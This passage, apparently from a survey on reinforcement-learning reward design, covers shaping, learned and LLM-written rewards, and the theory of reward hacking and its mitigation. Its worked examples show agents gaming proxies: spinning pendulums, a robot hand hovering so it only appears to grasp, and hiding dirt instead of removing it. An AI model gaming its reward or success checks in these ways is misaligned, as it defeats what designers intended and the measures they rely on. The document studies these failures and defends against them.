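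The zero-potential rule had the side effect of rewarding steps into lava. Both potentials were negative away from the goal, so stepping into lava, which ends the episode, raised the potential to zero. Halfway along the route, the straight-line version gave a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal. Dying was never optimal, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. During the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, however, 53% of episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. The guarantee covers only the best final policy and does not protect the agent during training, which matters when training a real robot.

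On the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned and went in loops. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal, because a negative potential adds a small reward for every step of delay. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that delay reduced the reward instead, but two of ten new runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

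Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained a PPO agent to play a broker who chooses how fast to trade while one client trades on private information and other orders arrive at random. The game has an exact solution, and they used the value function of its best strategy as the potential, so the potential's quality was not in doubt. The expected reward for each step was then highest for the best action and fell with the square of the distance from it, which made the reward horizon, in Laud's terms, one step.

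They trained five pairs of agents for four million steps each, using the same initial weights and market data within each pair. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and three of the five pairs improved. The exact strategy earned 0.13, while unshaped agents with the same network averaged −7.06 in the main experiment. The interval therefore includes both serious harm and a gain large enough to close that gap of 7.19.

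The network could copy the best strategy closely when Wong and Campajola trained it on the correct actions, so the difficulty lay in learning from rewards. In unshaped agents, the critic picked the better of two nearby actions only 52% of the time. Shaping also made the rewards about 75% more variable from step to step, probably because both random orders and the broker's own trades change the potential. Even when a potential makes the average reward for each action exactly right, the learner can still need many samples to tell a good action from a slightly worse one.

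## The case for learned or machine-written rewards

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, but it doesn't correct mistakes in that reward. Supporters of learned rewards expect such mistakes, because people are poor at turning what they want into a formula. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is often easier to tell whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it. On this view, the designer should supply evidence about the goal, such as a draft reward, choices between videos or a written description, and let software produce the formula.

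### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want only in those situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a calculation. In its example, a robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, forgetting that the robot might also encounter lava.

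The reward for a path is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ counts the features of the path, such as the number of grass cells, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer intends and $\tilde w$ the weights they write down. A robot that optimises $\tilde w$ on the training map produces average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that designers are more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour on that map:

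$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

where $Z$ adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

No path on the training map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever the designer writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and $Z$. The zero that the designer wrote for lava therefore gives the robot no information about this weight. If the robot's prior allowed any value from −1 to 1, its posterior allows the same range.

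Even with this uncertainty, the robot would drive straight through the lava if it maximised expected reward, because that is the same as planning with the average weight, which here is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the distribution and score each step of a path by the worst of them. If the lowest sampled lava weight is close to −1, the robot goes around the lava unless the detour lowers the reward by more than about 1 for each lava cell avoided.

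The same reasoning would apply to a pendulum tested on a rig with a stop that prevents full turns. The tests would provide no evidence about how the designer rates spinning, so a cautious controller would avoid spinning when moved to a rig without the stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled reward hacking. Two sensors give matching readings on every training map, but on the test map one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The designer could have meant either sensor, so the cautious robot heads for a target that both detect. In simulation, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and the designer had fitted the reward to raw 50-dimensional observations. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and target, because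 it often labelled lava as one of those.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards, and the true reward has to be roughly a weighted sum of the available features. The simulated designers' errors were simple and independent, but real designers' errors may not be.

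A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), has the program ask the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions that would reveal most about the intended reward. The paper reports that this substantially outperformed the original method in the test environments.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A designer can also skip the formula and judge behaviour directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed how in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watch pairs of short clips of the agent and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict a reward for each step, so that the preferred clip gets the higher total. If the predicted totals are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers the first clip is

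$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the predicted rewards total 5 for one clip and 3 for another, the model predicts that people will choose the first 88% of the time. The agent trains on the predicted reward, and people compare clips of its new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues solved Atari games and simulated walking tasks this way, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the agents sometimes did better than with the normal reward, because the human judges shaped the reward better than whoever wrote the normal one.

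Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, because adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. But that constant can determine whether a cart-pole agent gains by driving off the track and ending the episode. The designer therefore still has to set the zero point or prevent the agent from ending episodes early.

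The human judges can also be wrong. In one task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The mistake was in the judges' choices, which the reward model may have matched perfectly. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

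Krakovna and colleagues describe another fault, in which the human judges are right but the reward model generalises badly to behaviour it has not seen. More comparisons do help here, because the agent's attempts to exploit the model appear in later clips and the judges can rate them lower.

*Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the human judge with a sparse reward. Its program ranks the agent's attempts by sparse return and fits a dense reward to the ranking. On several simulated locomotion tasks, agents learned much faster with the fitted reward than with the sparse reward alone, and sometimes as fast as with a hand-designed dense reward.

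Memarian and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies if they rank all trajectories in the same order and the environment is deterministic. The result can fail when the environment is random. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 under one reward and 0, 1 and 10 under another. Both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order, but a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst is worth 0.6 on average under the first and 3 under the second. The gamble is therefore better than a guaranteed middle outcome only under the second reward.

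The condition is also too strict to help when the original reward is given only for success. Every failed trajectory then has a return of zero, so an equivalent reward must give all failures the same return, whatever their length. This is possible only if every step before success has zero reward, which makes the new reward as sparse as the original. Any speed-up must then come from ranking some failures above others, which the theorem does not cover.

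### Rewards written as code

A third route is to have a language model write the reward function as a program that a person can read. Eureka established this approach in 2023. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence describing the task, and asked for 16 reward functions. They trained a policy with each one and scored the policy with the benchmark's own measure of success, called a fitness function. They then gave GPT-4 the best reward function and statistics from its training run, including the value of each reward term at several points, and asked for 16 revised versions. Each search had five rounds, and they ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 candidates.

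The statistics helped GPT-4 identify which term to change. When Ma and colleagues gave it only the fitness score, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

The Eureka paper reports that its method outperformed expert human rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since the paper also says that Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which favoured them in the comparison. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its rewards using the same fitness function that decided the final comparison, while the human rewards came with the benchmarks. The final scores also used the best of ten checkpoints from each training run, so a policy that succeeded briefly and then got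 worse could still score well.

Eureka did even better when its search began from a human-written reward, including a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them. Some of Eureka's best rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones.

### How machine-written rewards fail

Language models make some of the same mistakes as human designers. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid worlds, where an agent might have to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One common fault was a bonus given at every step, which they call reward flooding. In one case the model gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time.

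The size of the bonus looks harmless. But suppose that the agent walks around a block of three by three cells, so that eight of every twelve actions are steps forward and the rest are turns. At the study's $\gamma$ of 0.99, circling is worth

$$\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{0.02}{1-0.99} \approx 1.3$$

The standard reward for reaching the goal in these grid worlds is at most 1, so circling was the optimal policy unless the generated code also raised that reward.

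The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action. These errors disappeared when the prompt documented every action and variable.

Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its reward up to three times. After a short training run, a program checked for warning signs, such as a high return with a low success rate, and described them to the model. The table gives average success rates over ten training seeds.

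| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The revised reward did better than the first attempt on all five tasks, but on the last two the agent did best without any shaping. Much of the improvement may have come from better instructions, because the revision prompt listed common mistakes and the original prompt did not. When the revision prompt contained only the training numbers and a request to improve, success on KeyCorridor was 11.5%. Adding the general list of mistakes, without any diagnosis of the particular reward, raised it to 70.7%.

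In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same full instructions and tried three models on two tasks. On KeyCorridor, revision raised success from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku. On DoorKey, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% on its first attempt. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Stronger models with good documentation may therefore need a repair loop less, at least on tasks as simple as these.

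### When to trust a candidate reward

Comparing candidate rewards early in training takes less compute than training a full policy with each. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested when such early comparisons can be trusted. They copy a partly trained agent, train each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and score all the copies with the same success measure. Starting from the same agent removes differences due to initial weights and past experience.

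While the agent was still weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured a dense reward that only helped at the start. This is partly because weak agents rarely succeed under any reward. If two candidate rewards have raised the success rate to 0.1% and 0.5%, and the copy trained on each gets 100 test episodes, there is a 55% chance that neither copy succeeds.

Wu and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a cabinet, either using a reward close to the true task throughout or starting with a short warm-up on the dense reward before switching to the closer one. Over eight seeds, the warm-up raised the average peak success rate from 0.215 to 0.389 and the final rate from 0.022 to 0.163. A warm-up twice as long reached only 0.233 and 0.089. The large drop from peak to final success also shows that scoring only the best checkpoint can greatly overstate how well a reward works.

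When language models wrote the rewards, the benefit of the warm-up depended on the set of candidate rewards. It raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set and from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. Wu and colleagues therefore do not recommend a fixed schedule. Their method also needs a reliable success measure to identify a good reward, because it uses that measure to score the copies.

### Rewards from images and instructions

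Vision-language models could supply a reward for tasks where nobody has written code to measure success. One common method uses CLIP, a network that turns images and text into vectors, and rewards the agent when the vector of the camera image is similar to that of the instruction. *VLM-AR3L* found that vision-language models did no better than guessing at comparing cart-pole images. Results on robot arms are mixed. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that current models are far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at judging ordinary images or text. *MARVL* (2026) shows that their rewards did not track progress on a button-pressing task, even when an ideal controller performed it.

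*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that paraphrasing an instruction can produce contradictory rewards for the same robot movement. A designer could therefore request the reward with several wordings of the instruction and distrust it where the results differ.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tests an agent trained on such a reward alone. The vision-language model's binary reward often indicated success before a nut-assembly task was complete, and the agent learned to collect these false rewards. Its predicted reward became high, but it never completed the task. Only the simulator's success measure revealed the reward hacking.

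In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) add an image-text similarity score to an existing reward. They first tested the score on images taken at known stages of successful attempts, and it rose from one stage to the next in 72% of cases. They report faster learning and higher success rates when they added the score to hand-written dense rewards.

Their formula has a familiar weakness, though. With $\Phi$ as the similarity score, the added bonus is

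$$0.5\,\sigma(\Phi)\,\bigl(1+\max(0,\Phi'-\Phi)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi'$ is the score after the step, and the factor $\sigma$, which depends on the current score, rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 and passes 0.5 at a score of 0.7.

The last factor rewards increases in the score but does not penalize decreases, like the progress bonus that made the pendulum spin. Looping gains little here, however, because the rest of the bonus is larger. Holding the score at 0.8 earns about 0.37 per step, while moving back and forth between 0.7 and 0.8 earns about 0.3. The greater risk is that the agent lingers short of success. If success ends the episode, holding a score of 0.8 forever is worth about 37 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the reward for finishing has to be larger than that.

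### When the success measure becomes a target

Eureka's search depends on a hand-written fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) tries to do without one. Its system, LEARN-Opt, gives a language model a description of the machine and the task. The model writes candidate rewards and three programs that measure performance, and the programs vote on the best candidate.

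Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches per task with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. They retrained policies with each chosen reward on four new seeds and scored the policies with measures written by people. The table compares these scores with those from the simulator's default rewards. The last column comes from a version of LEARN-Opt that used the human-written measures during its search.

| Task and measure | Default | Eureka, best / average | LEARN-Opt, best / average | With human measures, average |
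|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.16 |

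The best LEARN-Opt reward beat the default on four of the five tasks, but the average one did worse than the default on all five. The same was true of Eureka. A user therefore has to run several searches and pick the best result. Cardenoso and Caarls picked it using the human measures, and without those a user would have to trust the model's own measures again. Human measures also improved the average search considerably for the quadcopter and the ant, though not for the cart-pole.

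A repair loop can also go wrong when it has no measure of success. Wang and colleagues applied theirs to two simulated running machines without defining success for either. The program recorded a success rate of zero alongside a return of about 2,000, which it flagged as reward hacking in every round. The language model then removed reward terms that had been helping. On Hopper, a one-legged machine, the revised rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the default reward with the same amount of training. Replacing the check with one based on the trend in returns stopped the false warnings but did not improve the Hopper result.

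Even a reasonable measure becomes less trustworthy when a search uses it to choose rewards, because the search, unlike ordinary training, selects for policies that exploit the measure's errors. Suppose that one candidate reward in 100 produces a policy that exploits a gap in the measure to outscore every policy that does the task as intended. A search through 80 candidates then has a 55% chance of including at least one such reward, and a search through 400 has a 98% chance. Forward speed, the measure for the ant and the humanoid, has such a gap because it doesn't account for posture.

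The remedy is to keep a second check outside the search. Ma and colleagues accept that a fitness function may not match what people want, and they tested human feedback on a running humanoid. A person watched the policies and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. They then showed 20 other people videos of the resulting policy and the one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, which ran slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

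## Whether stronger optimisation makes gaming worse, and what limits it

Eureka's humanoid gained speed, but its gait got worse. If optimising a proxy harder often has this kind of effect, better algorithms and larger networks will make reward design more difficult. A stronger learner should help when the only problem is a local optimum, as with the leaning pendulum, so the concern is proxies that reward the wrong behaviour more than the right one.

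### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy with a true reward, which is the intended objective written as a reward function. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

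Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one return and lowers the other. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for every step a pendulum spends within 30 degrees of upright, and the true reward is 1 for every step it spends balancing. The table gives the average reward per step for four policies.

| Policy | Proxy | True |
|---|---|---|
| Hang | 0 | 0 |
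| Balance in one episode out of ten, otherwise hang | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Spin at 8 rad/s | 0.17 | 0 |
| Balance | 1 | 1 |

The proxy and true rewards do not rank any two of hanging, spinning and balancing in opposite orders, because hanging and spinning tie under the true reward. They do rank spinning and the policy that balances in a tenth of its episodes in opposite orders, since switching from that policy to spinning raises the proxy return from 0.10 to 0.17 and lowers the true return from 0.10 to 0.

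Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can use any stochastic policy, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or one is trivial (it gives every policy the same return).

The pendulum example contains the main idea of the proof. If a non-trivial pair is unhackable, some policy must be best under both rewards and some policy worst under both. At the start of each episode, an agent can pick the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Under each reward, every other policy has the same return as one of these mixtures. Spinning matches $\lambda = 0$ under the true reward and $\lambda = 1/6$ under the proxy, so any mixture in between gives a reversal. A pair avoids reversals only if every policy matches the same $\lambda$ under both rewards, which makes the rewards equivalent.

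These mixtures require the agent to remember its choice for the whole episode. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that depend only on the current state. The result also holds if the designer considers only policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies.

The result does not hold for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three equally valuable rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, a reward for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the reward counts. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the other two rooms together are worth more. Once the robot can clean a room with some probability, the two-room reward becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic earns 1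 under both the proxy and the true reward, but cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward.

Potential-based shaping falls under the exception for equivalent rewards because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The shaping term varies from step to step but is trivial on its own, so adding it neither creates nor removes reversals between the task reward and the true reward.

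### Why the true return can rise and then fall

A hackable pair of proxy and true rewards causes harm only if training moves to a policy with a higher proxy return but a lower true return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of when this happens. It represents each policy by its visit counts, the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of each visit count times its reward, so each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of visit counts. The possible visit counts fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

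Optimisation moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the first part of this path also raises the true return. A later part can lower it, because the path along the face no longer follows the proxy's direction.

Suppose a cleaning robot has three units of effort. Hiding a patch of dirt takes one unit and removing it takes two. The proxy gives a reward of 1 for either, but the true reward is 1 for removal and 0 for hiding. If the robot starts from no work and follows the steepest increase in proxy return, it increases hiding and removal equally until it hides one patch and removes another, which uses all its effort. The proxy return is then 2 and the true return is 1. After that, the robot can raise the proxy return only by removing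 less dirt, since each patch it stops removing frees enough effort to hide two. It ends up hiding three patches and removing none, for a proxy return of 3 and a true return of 0.

The proxy gain per unit of distance also falls, from 1.41 on the first stretch to 0.45 on the second. Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the two rewards. Their rule ends training when

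$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta\;\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

In the cleaning example, the angle is 45 degrees and the proxy's length is 1.41, so the threshold is 1. Training stops with one patch hidden and one removed. If the designer wrongly assumed that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.37 and training would continue until the robot only hid dirt. Even when training stops in time, the robot gives up a third of the possible true return, because it could have removed 1.5 patches by putting all its effort into removal.

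Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. To vary the strength of optimisation, they changed how far the policy could depart from choosing actions at random. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Since the rewards were random, we cannot infer from the 19.3% how often rewards written by designers would fail.

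### Larger networks and sudden drops

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the best-known early experiments on stronger learners. It uses nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID social-distancing rules, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

They sort the faults into three kinds. A misweighted proxy has the right terms but the wrong weights. An ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as rewarding average speed when the goal is short commutes. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the learner became more capable.

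| Task | Kind of fault | Fault | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration penalty too small | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Misweighting | Too little weight on health | No |
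| COVID | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost | Yes |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the merging task with speed as the proxy, small networks drove their car onto the motorway. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers never arrived. With one of 20 cars stopped, the average speed rises once the other 19 travel more than about 5.3% faster.

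They also made learners more capable in other ways. Giving the traffic controller finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists no fall in true reward for that proxy.

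A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards gave little protection against hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation across 30 runs of a given policy and found hacking even when it was strongly positive. A correlation measured on one policy's behaviour is weak evidence about behaviour that only a more capable policy can produce.

Some of the falls in true reward depend on a debatable definition of it. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the patient's expected cost as the true reward, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. A doctor might prefer the larger networks' treatment. The merging result does not have this problem, since few people would call a permanently stopped car a success.

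Later work mostly supports the finding that true reward can fall as optimisation gets stronger, though it does not have to. Karwowski and colleagues found no fall in about four fifths of their experiments, and they give a geometric explanation of why closer proxies are safer. They also cite experiments on language models by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which true reward rose and fell less sharply with larger reward models and more training data. Better proxies can therefore offset some of the effect of stronger optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in large models, where high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training but no longer does so later, on unfamiliar outputs.

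Reward hacking seems to emerge suddenly less often than Pan and colleagues' results suggest. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. These figures describe changes over training time, whereas most of Pan and colleagues' jumps came from larger networks. The percentages are rough because experts labelled only 2,156 of the study's 15,247 episodes, and the detectors being tested labelled the rest.

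Better training can also reveal behaviour that did not appear in years of ordinary use. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the half-cheetah robot learned to cartwheel, moving so much faster than under earlier policies that it broke the simulator.

### Whether hackability is too strict a standard

Almost every proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, including many that train good controllers. The definition counts a reversal even if no learner would come across it, and they accept that this is arguably too strict. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would give a low rank to a policy that does. They add that simple policies with low proxy return and high true return are more worrying. Training may pass through them early, making the proxy look trustworthy before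 the true return falls.

They suggest counting a reversal only when the true returns differ by more than some tolerance. Among policies that mix hanging, spinning and balancing, a constant spin under the 30-degree threshold can outrank only those that balance less than a sixth of the time, so the true returns in a reversal never differ by more than 0.17. Under the progress bonus with a weight of 10, spinning outranks even perfect balancing, a difference of 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the threshold would therefore pass and the bonus would fail. But this result depends on which behaviours the designer includes. A rod propped at a 20-degree tilt earns the full threshold reward without balancing, so the threshold would also fail if the mixtures included it.

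A tolerance still doesn't show whether the trained agent does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an agent can fall short of the best possible result and still be useful. They compare its value $V$ with the value $V^{\emptyset}$ of not deploying an agent at all. To measure the severity of a loss, they add $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

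$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp})$$

In the grid-world example, $V^{\emptyset}$ is about 7.8 and $V^{\perp}$ is 0, so an agent with a value of 3.9 has lost half of the value that could be lost. A pendulum with no controller hangs still and scores zero for balancing. A policy that spins the pendulum is useless by this standard but does no harm unless it damages something.

The strict definition is right for a designer who wants a guarantee that holds for any learner, but it is a poor predictor of what a particular learner will do. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent hacking, designers must restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation, or give up optimising rewards altogether.

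### Staying close to a trusted policy

One way to limit optimisation is to start from a policy that already behaves acceptably. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it reward hacking when optimising a proxy gives a lower true return than this reference policy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the resulting objective as

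$$J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\Vert\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $J$ is an average reward per step, $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and $\mu$ is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state and action. The chi-squared divergence is the sum of $\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over states and actions, minus 1, so it grows quickly when the new policy spends time on states and actions that the reference policy rarely visits.

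With a weight of 10, the progress bonus gives 1.44 per step for spinning and 1 for balancing. Suppose that the reference policy balances 90% of the time, hangs for 9% and spins for 1%, and that each behaviour is a single state. This proxy then has a correlation of 0.88 with a reward for balancing. A policy that always spins has a divergence of 99 from the reference policy, and the penalty cuts its score from 1.44 to 0.08. Always balancing gives a divergence of only 0.11, so the score falls from 1 to 0.95. Spinning is rare enough in the reference policy that the penalty makes it score below balancing, although the proxy itself rewards spinning more.

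Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on tasks including Pan and colleagues' environments. Keeping the new policy's state visits close to the reference policy's led to better true performance on every task. A more common method keeps the two policies' action probabilities close in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues found this hard to tune in some environments, where it either failed to prevent hacking or blocked useful improvement. The two measures can differ because a small change in action can lead to very different states. On the pendulum, one weaker push near the top can determine whether the rod settles or goes round again.

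The method depends on the quality of the reference policy. If that policy never gets the rod above 49 degrees, balancing has an infinite penalty and the agent cannot learn the swing-up. The designer also has to estimate $r$ without access to the true reward.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Liu and colleagues use the same correlation differently. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose lowest return across all of them is highest. With the proxy rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, this worst case works out as

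$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\Vert\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

This penalty is more precise than Laidlaw and colleagues' because the subtraction under the root removes the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy accounts for.

The formula also gives a lower bound on how much the true return improves over the reference policy, in units of the true reward's standard deviation. In the pendulum example, the bound is 0.19 for always balancing and −3.0 for always spinning. The actual changes are 0.33 and −3.0. A designer could therefore tell in advance that balancing is an improvement, without knowing the true reward.

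Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments, which is unsurprising because their method optimises worst-case returns. Their more useful finding is that average reward was also higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations. They also developed a version for true rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. It shows which weights would do the most damage, so a designer can check whether that worst case is plausible.

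The bound does not cover policies that visit states the reference policy never reaches. The correlation does not constrain the reward in those states, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. If the designer overestimates $r$, the true reward may lie outside the set, in which case the bound no longer applies.

### Constraints instead of penalties

A penalty subtracts reward for unwanted behaviour, so the agent will still behave that way whenever it gains more reward than it loses. A constraint instead limits the total amount of unwanted behaviour, and the agent maximises its reward within that limit.

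In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small test with four patches of dirt and a bin. A simulated sensor counts cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earns the same score as picking it up. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. An agent trained on the sensor reading with potential-based shaping covered two patches and delivered none to the bin.

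Osei defines the cost as the number of patches the agent covers, plus one if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that disappears from the sensor reading has then either reached the bin or added to the cost, so

$$\text{rise in sensor count} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

A hard limit of $K$ on the cost would guarantee at least as many deliveries as the rise in the sensor count minus $K$. The robot might still clean nothing, because staying still also satisfies the limit.

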